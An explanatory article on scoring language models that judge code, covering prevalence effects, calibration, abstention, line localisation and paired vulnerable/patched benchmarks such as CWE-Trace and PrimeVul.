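# Calibration, abstention and localisation: measuring language models that judge code

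## What a code judge reports and how its verdicts are scored

A code judge is a language model that reads a piece of code and returns a verdict on whether the code is correct or secure, usually without running it. Software teams use code judges to review code changes, security researchers use them to search large projects for vulnerabilities (faults an attacker can exploit), and AI developers use them to grade code written by other models. All of them need to know how far they can trust the verdicts. Accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, is the number they most often get.

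Accuracy measures only part of a code judge's performance. Two judges with the same accuracy can make opposite errors, one passing vulnerable code and the other flagging sound code. A judge may also attach a confidence to its verdict, decline to answer, or point to the lines at fault, and it can do any of these well or badly whatever its accuracy. Researchers have borrowed measures for these abilities from weather forecasting, pattern recognition and web search. The measures are simple, but a useless judge can score very well on several of them, and it takes some arithmetic to see how. Many of the published scores also come from small or older models, so a poor score from 2024 is weak evidence about a later model.

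### Outputs and labels

The judge's verdict either flags code as faulty or vulnerable, or passes it as acceptable. Flagging acceptable code is a false alarm, and passing faulty or vulnerable code is a miss. Most papers use "false positive" and "false negative" instead, but these terms can be ambiguous. A study of program correctness may treat "correct" as the positive class while a study of security treats "vulnerable" as positive, so a "false positive" would be a miss in the first study and a false alarm in the second.

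Along with its verdict, a judge may report a confidence between 0 and 1, a list of suspect lines (localisation), and a prose explanation. It may also abstain, which usually hands the case to a person or another tool. Some studies define confidence as the probability that the verdict is right, others as the probability that the code is vulnerable. If a judge passes a function and reports 0.9 confidence in its verdict, it puts the probability of a vulnerability at 0.1. Misreading the 0.9 as the probability of a vulnerability would turn a confident pass into a confident flag. In the calculations that follow, confidence is the probability that the verdict is right.

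Scoring a judge's verdicts requires knowing the truth about the code, which for correctness mostly comes from tests. Spiess, Gros and colleagues (2024), in *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code*, preferred tests to comparison with a reference solution, since a correct program need not match the reference character by character. They also note that a test suite may be incomplete or mistaken, and that a "flaky" test can pass and fail on the same code. When an incomplete suite labels a faulty program correct, a judge that spots the fault is scored as raising a false alarm.

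For security, a working exploit is the strongest basis for labelling code vulnerable, but failing to build one proves little. Exploits also take a lot of work to build, so large datasets rely instead on fixing commits, which are recorded changes to a project's code that repair a known vulnerability. Dataset builders label the old version of every function changed by such a commit as vulnerable, and label the new versions and the unchanged functions as non-vulnerable. The old and new versions of one function form a vulnerable-patched pair, which tests whether a judge can tell the two apart.

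However, developers often tidy up surrounding code in the same commit, and the recipe labels all of it vulnerable. In *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024) measured how often such labels are correct. Three of them read 50 functions labelled vulnerable from each of several datasets, and they added figures from an earlier audit of the same kind. The labels were correct for 25% of these functions in BigVul, a widely used collection, and 60% in DiverseVul. The figure for CodeXGLUE was 24%, even though its builders had paid for human annotation of the commits. The only high figure was 94%, for SVEN, whose builders checked 1,606 functions by hand. Ding and colleagues then built their own dataset, PrimeVul, which accepts a function as vulnerable only if it is the only one the commit changed or if the entry in the US National Vulnerability Database points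 to it. The first rule gave 86% correct labels and the second gave 92%.

Only 25% of the functions that BigVul labels vulnerable actually are. A judge that never erred would pass the other 75% as harmless, and would be scored as finding only a quarter of the vulnerabilities.

The "non-vulnerable" label rests on even less evidence, because it often means only that nobody has reported a problem. Chakraborty, Arumugam and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Performance of Deep Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection on Realistic Datasets*, call such functions "uncertain" for that reason. They also found that 15% of the vulnerable samples in another dataset, ReVeal, appear a second time with the opposite label, because one commit left the function unchanged and a later commit fixed it. In any study that uses such labels, some of the code counted as false alarms is presumably vulnerable.

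### Accuracy when faults are rare

If 20 of 1,000 functions are vulnerable, the prevalence is 2%. This is about the rate in the Chromium browser, where Chakraborty and colleagues count 3,137 known vulnerable functions among 153,057. A program that passes all 1,000 functions without reading them is right 980 times, so it has an accuracy of 98%.

Suppose a judge catches 16 of the 20 vulnerable functions and raises false alarms on 49 of the other 980. With 4 misses and 49 false alarms, its accuracy is 94.7%, lower than the 98% scored by the program that calls every function safe without reading it. Accuracy also doesn't show that only 16 of the judge's 65 flags are right, which matters to anyone who has to work through them.

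The standard remedies measure the two kinds of error separately. Recall is the share of vulnerable code that the judge flags, here 16 of 20, or 80%, and the miss rate is the remaining 20%. The false-alarm rate is the share of acceptable code that it flags, 49 of 980, or 5%. Precision is the share of flags that are right, 16 of 65, or 25%. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R, 2PR / (P + R), which is 0.38 here. The program that passes everything has a recall of zero and, by convention, an F1 of zero.

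Precision depends on prevalence, and heavily. Suppose the same judge, with the same 80% recall and 5% false-alarm rate, gets a balanced test of 500 vulnerable and 500 acceptable functions:

| | 20 vulnerable in 1,000 | 500 vulnerable in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable functions caught | 16 | 400 |
| False alarms | 49 | 25 |
| Accuracy | 94.7% | 87.5% |
| Precision | 25% | 94% |
| F1 | 0.38 | 0.86 |
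| Accuracy of passing everything | 98% | 50% |

Nothing about the judge has changed between the columns. With prevalence π, recall r and false-alarm rate a,

precision = π·r / (π·r + (1 − π)·a)

and at 2% prevalence the second term of the denominator swamps the first unless a is tiny. For half of its flags to be right, this judge would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 5% to about 1.6%.

People who build intrusion detectors for computer networks have known this since 2000, when Stefan Axelsson published the base-rate argument for their field. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, revisited it and concluded that researchers still had no clear idea how low a false-alarm rate must be. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) separates two mistakes. One is to report an unsuitable measure, such as accuracy when faults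 are rare. The other is to report a sound measure but interpret it as if faults were common, as someone does who expects the 94% in the table to hold in a real project.

Both mistakes turn up in practice. Chakraborty and colleagues trained two neural detectors, DeepWukong and LineVul, on data in which vulnerable code was realistically rare. Both scored 99% accuracy with 0% precision and 0% recall. These are specialised networks that predate the use of chat models as judges, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on architecture. Ding and colleagues trained UniXcoder, a model with 125 million parameters, on BigVul and tested it on the PrimeVul test set of 695 vulnerable and 25,216 benign functions. Its accuracy was 97.27%, slightly below the 97.32% it would have scored by labelling every function benign, and its F1 was 1.94%.

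A test set with too many vulnerable functions can also inflate a judge's scores. *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (2026) tested language models on vulnerable functions only. False alarms are then impossible, so accuracy equals recall and precision is 1.0 by construction, as the paper acknowledges. A program that flagged everything would get a perfect score. Even a deliberately imbalanced test set may contain a larger share of vulnerable functions than real code does. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Multilingual Vulnerability Detection at Dual Granularities* (2025) added an imbalanced test to its balanced one, with 1,019 vulnerable and 5,032 benign functions. That is a prevalence of 17%, about eight times that of Chromium.

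F1 is the usual fallback, and *An Empirical Study of the Imbalance Issue in Software Vulnerability Detection* (2026) describes it as balancing precision against recall. Ding and colleagues consider it insufficient because it combines false alarms and misses into one penalty, while developers facing mostly sound code suffer chiefly from false alarms and will stop reading them. They propose first fixing a tolerable false-alarm rate, 0.5% in their experiments, and then reporting the miss rate at that setting. CodeBERT, another small model, had an F1 of 63% on BigVul but missed 82% of the vulnerable functions when its false-alarm rate was held to 0.5%. The miss rate at a fixed false-alarm rate seems the most useful single figure for anyone deploying a judge. Measuring it requires a judge that returns a graded score rather than only yes or no, because limiting false alarms means moving a threshold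 along that score.

### Where a confidence comes from

That score can come from the model's own token probabilities. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every candidate for the next one. Spiess and colleagues ask a model to answer "True" or "False" to whether some code is correct, and take the probability of the token "True" as the confidence. Since the model also gives some probability to variants such as a lower-case "true", they also use a second version that considers only "True" and "False" and rescales their probabilities to sum to 1.

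Averaging or multiplying the token probabilities of a longer text measures how likely the text is, not how likely the code is to be correct. Spiess and colleagues examined thousands of line completions generated by models of the GPT-3.5 era. Of the completions with an average token probability above 90%, only 52% passed their tests.

One can also ask the model to state its confidence as a number. This works with any model, including those whose providers don't release token probabilities. But the model generates this number as text, and nothing in the procedure ties it to how often the model is right. Sometimes the model gives no number, and Spiess and colleagues had to write extra logic for those cases.

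The remaining common method derives confidence from agreement among repeated answers. For example, an evaluator asks the model the same question ten times with random sampling switched on, and if eight of the ten answers flag the code, the confidence is 0.8. This takes ten runs instead of one. A refinement called semantic entropy groups the sampled answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread over the groups. This helps with open questions, where two differently worded answers can mean the same thing. A flag-or-pass verdict has only two possible meanings, so semantic entropy should add little to a plain count in that case.

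How much the choice of signal matters is unclear, because the recent comparisons come from outside code and their results may not hold for code without a test. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, withheld a model's least confident answers to factual questions and checked how many were wrong. Averaged over nine combinations of model and dataset, the share was 59% when they ranked answers by ordinary log-probability and 85% when they used semantic entropy. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, found almost no difference between the methods on mathematics with Qwen3-4B, a small open model. They measured how well each signal predicted whether the model could solve a problem, using F1 averaged over the two possible decisions. The lowest token probability in a single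 answer scored 0.76, agreement among five answers scored 0.78 with five times the generation, and semantic entropy scored 0.75.

### Calibration, and how an empty confidence can pass for a good one

A judge is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the verdicts it gives with confidence 0.8 should be right. In symbols, P(verdict right | confidence = p) = p for every p. A reliability curve is used to check this. It groups verdicts into bins of similar confidence and plots the share that are right in each bin against the bin's average confidence. The curve follows the diagonal if the judge is calibrated and falls below it if the judge is overconfident.

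Two numbers commonly summarise the match. The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average distance from the diagonal, with each bin weighted by its size. If bin i holds nᵢ of the N verdicts,

ECE = Σᵢ (nᵢ / N) · |share right in bin i − average confidence in bin i|

The Brier score skips the bins. It compares each confidence pⱼ with the outcome oⱼ, which is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one:

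Brier = (1 / N) · Σⱼ (pⱼ − oⱼ)²

Lower is better for both ECE and the Brier score. Suppose a judge gives 200 verdicts, 100 at confidence 0.9 and 100 at 0.6, and 60 in each group are right. The 0.6 group's accuracy matches its confidence, so it adds nothing to the ECE. The 0.9 group is off by 0.3 and makes up half of the verdicts, so the ECE is 0.15. For the Brier score, the 0.9 group contributes 60 × 0.1² + 40 × 0.9² = 33 and the 0.6 group contributes 60 × 0.4² + 40 × 0.6² = 24. Dividing the sum of 57 by 200 verdicts gives 0.285.

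This judge can improve its scores without judging code any better. If it reports a confidence of 0.6 for every verdict, its confidence equals its accuracy, so its ECE drops to 0 and its Brier score drops to 0.24. But a constant confidence can't help anyone decide which verdicts to check. The judge lacks discrimination, the ability to give right verdicts higher confidence than wrong ones.

The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right verdict has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The "AUC" reported in papers on vulnerability detection generally measures how well a score separates vulnerable code from acceptable code, and a judge can get different values on the two measures.

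A hypothetical "sorting judge" is also right 120 times in 200, but it reports higher confidence on verdicts that are more likely to be right. It gives 50 verdicts at 0.9, of which 45 are right, and 150 at 0.5, of which 75 are right.

| Judge | Verdicts | ECE | Brier | Skill score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 100 at 0.9 (60 right), 100 at 0.6 (60 right) | 0.15 | 0.285 | −0.19 | 0.50 |
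| Constant | 200 at 0.6 (120 right) | 0 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Sorting | 50 at 0.9 (45 right), 150 at 0.5 (75 right) | 0 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.66 |

ECE cannot distinguish the constant judge from the sorting judge. *Enhancing Trust in LLM-Generated Code Summaries with Calibrated Confidence Scores* (Virk, Devanbu and Ahmed, 2024) illustrates this with rain in Los Angeles. If it rains ten days a year, a forecaster who gives a 10/365 chance of rain every morning gets an ECE of zero.

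The skill score in the table deals with this by comparing a judge with the constant answer. If the judge is right a share q of the time, always answering q gives a Brier score of q(1 − q), here 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and

skill = (q(1 − q) − Brier) / (q(1 − q))

A positive value means the confidence scores better than the constant. Even values that look small can be respectable. Spiess and colleagues mention the German weather service, which treats 0.05 as the minimum for a good forecast, and the data-journalism site 538, which reached about 0.13 on World Cup matches.

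Virk and colleagues also write that a perfectly calibrated model would have a Brier score of 0. That is a slip, and their own q(1 − q) baseline contradicts it: the constant judge is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.24. Zero requires a judge that is certain every time and always right about it. The Brier score in fact mixes several things, and when all the verdicts in a group share one confidence it splits exactly:

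Brier = q(1 − q) + calibration gap − separation

The calibration gap is the average squared distance between confidence and record. Separation is the average squared distance between each group's record and the overall record q. The Brier score is 0.24 + 0.045 − 0 for the overconfident judge and 0.24 + 0 − 0.03 for the sorting judge. If a paper reports only the Brier score, readers cannot tell which term changed.

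The distinction also limits what recalibration can repair. Platt scaling, which Spiess and colleagues describe as a common approach, uses cases with known answers to fit a logistic curve that converts a model's raw confidences into ones that better match its accuracy. The overconfident judge is right 60% of the time whether it reports 0.9 or 0.6, so Platt scaling would output 0.6 for everything. The ECE would fall to zero, but the result would be the same as the constant judge.

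Another weakness of ECE is that it depends on how the verdicts are binned. Suppose a judge gives 100 verdicts at 0.9 confidence, of which 60 are right, and 100 at 0.6, of which 90 are right. With narrow bins that separate the two groups, the ECE is 0.3. With one wide bin that holds both, the average confidence and the share right are both 0.75, so the ECE is 0. An ECE reported without its binning is therefore hard to compare with other results.

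Empty confidence can also appear when a model makes a decision instead of inventing a number. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to say in advance whether it could solve a mathematics problem or should delegate it. One version chose to solve 82.4% of the problems, almost exactly the share it could solve (81.8%). But only 79.0% of its individual decisions were right, fewer than if it had always chosen to solve. A version trained by a different method got 87.8% of its decisions right.

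### Declining to answer

Discrimination pays off when the judge may abstain. Two quantities describe the result. Coverage is the share of cases on which the judge gives a verdict. Selective error is the share of those verdicts that are wrong:

coverage = verdicts given / all cases

selective error = wrong verdicts given / verdicts given

C. K. Chow worked out in 1957 and 1970 when a pattern-recognition system should refuse to classify, assuming all the relevant probabilities are known. It should abstain when the expected penalty for giving a verdict is higher than the penalty for abstaining. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong verdict and 0.2 for sending the case to a human reviewer. A verdict with probability p of being right has an expected penalty of 1 − p, so the system should abstain whenever p is below 0.8.

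El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, gave the field the vocabulary it still uses. They describe a pair of functions, one that classifies and one that decides whether to accept the classification. They also named the risk-coverage trade-off, which is between the error rate on accepted cases and the share of cases accepted. If a finite set of candidates contains a perfect classifier, a learner can reach zero error by answering only where all the candidates that fit the training data agree, and its coverage approaches 100% as the data grow. With an infinite set, that coverage is not guaranteed in general. Even for simple linear classifiers, they constructed a case in which a learner must reject everything to guarantee zero error.

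The judge gives a verdict only when its confidence exceeds a threshold, which can be varied. A high threshold gives few verdicts and, ideally, few errors. The risk-coverage curve plots selective error against coverage as the threshold falls. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) uses this curve as the full profile of such a system. The area under it is a common summary, and lower is better. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) reviews later methods that add statistical guarantees on the selective error.

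If the overconfident judge keeps only those of its 200 verdicts at 0.9, coverage falls to 50%, and 40 of the remaining 100 verdicts are wrong. This selective error of 40% is the same as at full coverage, so the risk-coverage curve is flat. Chow's rule makes matters worse here, because at a threshold of 0.8 it accepts the 0.9 verdicts as if each had an expected loss of 0.1. Their actual expected loss is 0.4, twice the loss assigned to asking a person. When the sorting judge keeps only its verdicts at 0.9, coverage drops to 25% and error to 10%. The area under its curve is 0.26, against 0.40 for the overconfident judge.

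Abstention therefore helps only if the withheld verdicts are worse than average. Zhang and colleagues derive an exact decomposition of selective error, and when the verdicts themselves stay the same it reduces to

selective error = (e − (1 − c)·w) / c

where e is the error with no abstention, c is coverage, and w is the share of withheld verdicts that would have been wrong. For the overconfident judge, w is 0.4, the same as e, and nothing improves. For the sorting judge w is 0.5. That modest difference is enough, at low coverage, to cut the error to a quarter.

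Comparing two judges that abstain takes care for the same reason. Zhang and colleagues give the example of one model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of them right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% right. Counted over all questions, the first gives fewer wrong answers (0.05% against 8%) and the second gives more right ones (72% against about 5%). Neither figure shows which model abstains better, because the second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about. A fair comparison is at equal coverage, and a judge that cannot adjust how often it abstains can be compared at only one level of coverage.

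Selective error can also mislead when faults are rare. Suppose the judge with 65 flags in 1,000 functions abstained on every function it would have flagged. It would pass the other 935, including 4 vulnerable ones, for 93.5% coverage and a selective error of 0.4%, but it would report no vulnerabilities. This could still be a sensible way to sort work for human reviewers, who would receive 65 functions, including 16 of the 20 vulnerable ones. Anyone reporting selective error therefore also needs to report how many of the errors were false alarms, how many were misses, and how many vulnerable functions the judge abstained on.

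### Naming the lines

When a judge only flags a 200-line function as faulty, someone still has to find the fault. If the judge also names the faulty lines, researchers compare them with the lines labelled as faulty. Line precision is the share of named lines that are labelled, line recall is the share of labelled lines that the judge names, and line F1 is the harmonic mean of the two.

Suppose the labelled lines are 41 and 42, and the judge answers 57, 42, 58, from most to least suspicious. One of its three lines is right, so precision is 1/3. It has found one of the two labelled lines, so recall is 1/2. F1 is 2 × (1/3) × (1/2) / (1/3 + 1/2) = 0.4. A judge that named every line of a 60-line function would have perfect recall and an F1 of 0.06.

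F1 does not account for the order of the list, but the order matters to a developer who starts at the top. Top-k measures whether any of the first k lines is labelled, so the answer 57, 42, 58 fails at Top-1 and succeeds at Top-3. Reciprocal rank is 1 divided by the position of the first labelled line, here 1/2, and papers average it over many functions as the mean reciprocal rank. Both measures depend only on the first labelled line in the list, so a judge that found line 42 loses no score for never mentioning line 41. This is harmless if one line leads the reader to the other, but misleading if the fault depends on both.

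Labels are less reliable for individual lines than for whole functions. Dataset builders tend to label the lines that a fixing commit deleted or changed, but if the fix only inserts a missing length check, somebody has to decide which existing line to blame. Exact matching also gives zero to an answer that names a line close to the labelled one, the same score as an answer from the far end of the file, though a reviewer who went to the nearby line would probably see the problem.

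## Equal accuracy from opposite errors: the CWE-Trace study

In *Calibration Without Comprehension*, Zibaeirad and Vieira (2026) tested eight language models on vulnerable and repaired code from the Linux kernel. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4.1-mini were both right about half the time, although DeepSeek-R1 labelled nearly all the code vulnerable and GPT-4.1-mini labelled nearly all of it safe. Half of the code was vulnerable, so a model can score about 50% either way without being able to tell vulnerable code from repaired code.

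The CWE-Trace benchmark contains 834 samples, a vulnerable and a patched version of the code for each of 417 known kernel vulnerabilities. Kernel faults often span several functions or files, so a sample includes the interacting functions and the definitions they rely on. In one case, a variable is a true/false flag where the code needs a counter, which a reader can discover only by checking a separate header file. Two reviewers checked 1,020 candidate samples by hand and removed cosmetic changes and cases whose context they could not recover.

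The historical set has 628 samples from vulnerabilities up to 2024, and a later set has 206 from 2025. A model that had memorised old vulnerabilities should do worse on the later set. The eight models averaged 44.3% on the historical set and 44.7% on the later one, so there was no drop. This is only weak evidence against memorisation, because models that score at or below chance on old code show no benefit from memorisation that could disappear on new code.

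Each model judged every sample twice, once with an open question and once with a hint naming a type of weakness to check for. The model could answer "vulnerable" or "safe", or abstain. Zibaeirad and Vieira also fine-tuned three models on each of five existing vulnerability datasets, which gave them 15 more judges. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged.

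### What the Directional Failure Index measures

To expose one-sided judges, Zibaeirad and Vieira define the Directional Failure Index, in percentage points:

index = share right on vulnerable code − share right on patched code

A judge that flags everything scores +100 and one that passes everything scores −100. Each share in the table below is for the historical set, averaged over the questions with and without a hint.

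| Model | Right on vulnerable code | Right on patched code | Accuracy | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (7B) | 97% | 3% | 50.0% | +94.8 |
| CodeLlama (7B) | 84% | 16% | 50.2% | +67.8 |
| Mistral (7B) | 54% | 42% | 48.2% | +11.9 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 29% | 70% | 49.7% | −41.4 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 7% | 92% | 49.6% | −85.5 |

DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4.1-mini leaned almost equally far in opposite directions on the 2025 code, at +90.8 and −89.3. CodeLlama had the best accuracy over both sets, at 52.1%.

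If a judge always answers and half the code is vulnerable, the index is just the flag rate on a different scale. With recall r and false-alarm rate a, the share right on patched code is 1 − a, so

index = r + a − 1 = 2 × (share of code flagged) − 1

accuracy = 1/2 + (r − a) / 2

DeepSeek-R1's +94.8 therefore means that it flagged 97.4% of the code. Its accuracy of 50.0% means that r and a were equal, so it flagged repaired code as often as vulnerable code. The index alone doesn't measure skill, since a perfect judge and a coin flip both score zero. Combined with accuracy, though, it gives both error rates, which a user needs. In a project with 1,000 functions, 20 of them vulnerable, DeepSeek-R1 would flag about 974 functions at these rates, and GPT-4.1-mini would catch one or two of the vulnerable ones.

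Averaging the index over the two prompts can hide the opposite errors it is meant to expose. Mistral's average of +11.9 makes it look like the most even-handed of the eight models. Without a hint, it was right on 88.2% of vulnerable code and 10.5% of patched code, an index of about +78. With a hint, the figures were 20.1% and 73.9%, an index of about −54.

### The model that mostly declined

Qwen3-4B gave a verdict on only 36.9% of the historical questions. Its accuracy was 14.3%, far below chance, because Zibaeirad and Vieira count each abstention as an error. The 628 samples, each with and without a hint, make 1,256 questions. Qwen3-4B answered about 463 of them and got 179 right:

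179 / 463 = 39% right among the verdicts given

Qwen3-4B's selective error was therefore 61%, whereas a program that always gives the same answer would have been wrong half the time. The study has no forced verdicts for the cases the model declined, so its error rate on them is unknown. Abstention helped only if the model would have been wrong on more than 61% of those cases, which is much worse than guessing. Its abstentions almost certainly did not pick out the cases it would get wrong.

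Fine-tuning appeared to transform this model:

| Qwen3-4B tuned on | Coverage | Accuracy, abstentions as errors | Right among verdicts given | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 36.9% | 14.3% | 39% | −26.9 |
| MegaVul | 80.3% | 41.7% | 52% | −25.2 |
| PrimeVul | 91.6% | 45.9% | 50% | −68.3 |
| VDISC | 91.8% | 46.4% | 51% | −38.7 |
| Devign | 93.8% | 46.6% | 50% | −90.9 |
| LineVul | 96.3% | 49.7% | 52% | −52.9 |

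Fine-tuning raised accuracy by 27 to 35 points, mainly because the model started to answer. If the untuned model had answered as often as the tuned versions, with 39% of its answers still correct, its accuracy would have risen by about two thirds as much. The remaining third comes from the share of correct answers rising from 39% to about 50%, which a model could also reach by always giving the same verdict. Replacing the untuned model's abstentions with coin flips would have raised its accuracy to about 46%, as high as the PrimeVul version's. The MegaVul version has the lowest accuracy of the five, but the share of its verdicts that were correct is one of the two highest.

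Zibaeirad and Vieira likewise attribute the gain to overcoming abstention. They call the general pattern "calibration without comprehension", meaning that tuning shifts a model's mix of answers towards that of the training labels without improving its understanding of the code. Their data cannot test calibration in the usual statistical sense, because they collected verdicts without confidence estimates.

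The CWE-Trace study also concludes that a model's original leaning dominates the effect of fine-tuning, but its figures support this less well. Llama 3.1 started at −41.4 and moved to +86.3 when tuned on VDISC and to −92.4 when tuned on PrimeVul. The study says fine-tuning often amplifies DeepSeek-R1's tendency to flag code, but all five tuned versions lean towards passing it. That comparison is also between different models, because the untuned DeepSeek-R1 had 7 billion parameters and the tuned one had 32 billion. The figures do support the more modest conclusion that tuning can change the flag rate a lot while discrimination stays near chance, since no tuned model scored above 51% on either set.

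### Abstentions, broken answers and what to count them as

If abstentions count as errors, guessing is always worthwhile for the judge, since a guess is sometimes right. This scoring suits a user who needs an answer on every function, but not one who would rather send doubtful cases to a reviewer, because it gives no credit for abstaining when the judge would have been wrong. Leaving abstentions out of the score rewards a judge that answers very little, so accuracy on the answered functions should be reported with coverage, the share of functions the judge answered.

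Counting abstentions as errors also distorts the index. Zibaeirad and Vieira give two formulas for it. The first divides by the number of verdicts given, so it ignores abstentions. The second, which they use for their results, counts abstentions as errors on both vulnerable and patched samples, so the index shrinks towards zero as coverage falls. Qwen3-4B was right on 0.8% of vulnerable samples and 27.7% of patched ones, which gives an index of −26.9 under the second formula. If it abstained equally often on both kinds, it was right on 2% of the vulnerable samples it answered and 75% of the patched ones, and the first formula would give about −73.

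Llama 3.1 tuned on Devign is a more extreme case. It gave verdicts on 4.1% of the historical questions and was never right about vulnerable code. Its published index is −3.7, the closest to zero of all 23 models on that set. If we again assume that abstentions are evenly spread, the first formula would give about −89.

Some of these abstentions were also probably not decisions to abstain. Zibaeirad and Vieira treat them as uncertainty that sends a case to manual review, but do not explain how they distinguished abstentions from unreadable answers. DeepSeek-R1 tuned on Devign gave verdicts on 95.8% of the historical questions but only 49.8% of the 2025 questions, and it gave no correct answers to the 206 questions in the 2025 set that included a hint. Both 2025 results would follow if it had answered nearly every question without a hint and none with one. Since the prompts had not changed,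 a formatting or processing failure seems a more likely cause than uncertainty.

*A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (Cichoń and Dmitruk, 2026) measured how often such failures happen. The study required every answer to begin with a verdict line and varied how much text a model could write. GPT-5.2 produced no verdict line in 19.3% of its answers with a limit of 1,024 tokens, 0.6% with 4,096 and none with 32,768. Qwen3-4B, which abstained heavily in CWE-Trace, always produced a verdict at the highest limit. This shows that the model can answer when it is asked for a verdict and has room to give one, but it doesn't prove that its abstentions in CWE-Trace were accidents, because the two studies used different code.

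Using another model to read the answers does not solve the problem. When Cichoń and Dmitruk gave 86 empty outputs to Grok 4.3 to interpret, it returned "not vulnerable" for all of them. Simple text matching can also fail. The matching rule missed the verdict of one small model, Ministral-3-8B, on 14.1% of functions because the model had put asterisks around it.

An unreadable answer should therefore lower coverage, but evaluators should count it separately from a deliberate abstention. They can rerun a broken answer or allow a longer one, whereas a reviewer may use a deliberate abstention to decide where to look. *SecLens* (Halder, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) scores the share of readable responses separately from detection. If the deployed system treats every unflagged function as safe, evaluators should count an unreadable answer about vulnerable code as a miss.

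### Paired testing since PrimeVul

CWE-Trace has equal amounts of vulnerable and patched code because it pairs each vulnerable sample with its patched version. Small paired collections existed before 2024, but Ding and colleagues made whole pairs the unit of scoring when they built PrimeVul. They were concerned that models judge code by its appearance. A security fix may only change a buffer size or add one check, so a model that reacts to the surrounding text will give both versions the same verdict. They collected 5,480 pairs whose two versions share at least 80% of their text, and classified the verdicts on each pair as correct, both flagged, both passed, or reversed.

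The first results were below the 25% of pairs that two independent coin flips would get right. StarCoder2, a 7-billion-parameter model tuned on PrimeVul, got 2.3% of pairs right and judged both versions safe in 88.3%. GPT-4, prompted to reason step by step, got 12.9% right.

The four outcomes contain everything in the CWE-Trace figures. If a judge always answers,

index = both flagged − both passed

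accuracy = 1/2 + (correct − reversed) / 2

Separate scores for vulnerable and patched samples limit the pair score but don't determine it, because they don't show which verdicts belong to the same pair. A judge must get both samples right to get a pair right, so its pair score cannot exceed the lower of the two separate scores. Without a hint, DeepSeek-R1 therefore got at most 4.5% of the historical pairs right, and GPT-4.1-mini at most 5.7%.

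The share of correct pairs still depends partly on how often a judge flags. If a judge flags each function with probability p without regard to its content, it gets p(1 − p) of pairs right and reverses the same share. Cichoń and Dmitruk therefore subtract reversed pairs from correct ones and call the result the net score, which is zero for such a judge at any p. They tested 68 models, several of them much stronger than those in CWE-Trace, on 1,000 pairs of C and C++ functions. Five of the results were:

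| Model | Correct | Both flagged | Both passed | Reversed | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 25.4% | 53.0% | 17.9% | 3.7% | 21.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.7% | 53.3% | 27.1% | 1.9% | 15.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 18.1% | 26.4% | 47.0% | 8.5% | 9.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.7% | 44.3% | 23.7% | 11.2% | 9.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.1% | 81.9% | 5.1% | 1.9% | 9.2 |

Qwen3-8B got more pairs right than Opus 4.8, but it also reversed about six times as many pairs as Opus did. Even Grok 4.3's net score corresponds to only 61% accuracy on single functions. For 37 of the 68 models, the net score was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and 64 models gave both versions the same verdict more often than expected by chance. Across 42 combinations of model and benchmark, F1 had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the share of pairs in which both versions were flagged, but only 0.16 with the share of correct pairs.

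Halder and colleagues tested 12 models on 203 vulnerable functions and their 203 patched versions, with a hint about the category of fault. Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged many functions and averaged an F1 of 0.62 over the categories, while GPT-5.4 flagged few and averaged 0.29. Flagging every function would have scored 0.67. GPT-5.4 scored higher than Haiku 4.5 on the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth and 1 for perfect ones. Halder and colleagues report the coefficient per dollar, and multiplying by the cost of each run gives about 0.12 for GPT-5.4 and 0.04 for Haiku 4.5.

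Their results are also evidence against treating a leaning as a fixed trait of a model. Qwen3-Coder had an index of +43.0 in CWE-Trace, but it hardly ever flagged anything in SecLens. The two studies used different prompts and code, and may have run different sizes of the model. Anyone who wants to know which way a judge leans should measure it with the prompt and the kind of code they will use.

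One defence of the models is that some pairs cannot be decided from a single function, because the vulnerability depends on how other code calls it. Cichoń and Dmitruk accept this, and nobody measured how well people do on their pairs. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) addresses this by keeping only 187 of 433 PrimeVul test pairs, limited to short functions and to fault types that can be identified from one function alone. The CWE-Trace samples include more context, and the models tested on them did no better, but those were mostly small models answering without examples or tools.

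However, missing context is probably not the whole explanation. Cichoń and Dmitruk trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activations, the numbers a model computes while reading. On pairs of nearly equal length, the classifier typically ranked the vulnerable version above the patched one 78% of the time. The written verdicts of the six models they compared scored 50% to 57% on the full set of pairs. The classifier seems to have learned to detect code that a patch adds, because its score fell to about 55% on patches that removed code. The activations therefore contain information about the edit, at least when it adds code, that the written verdicts mostly do not reflect.

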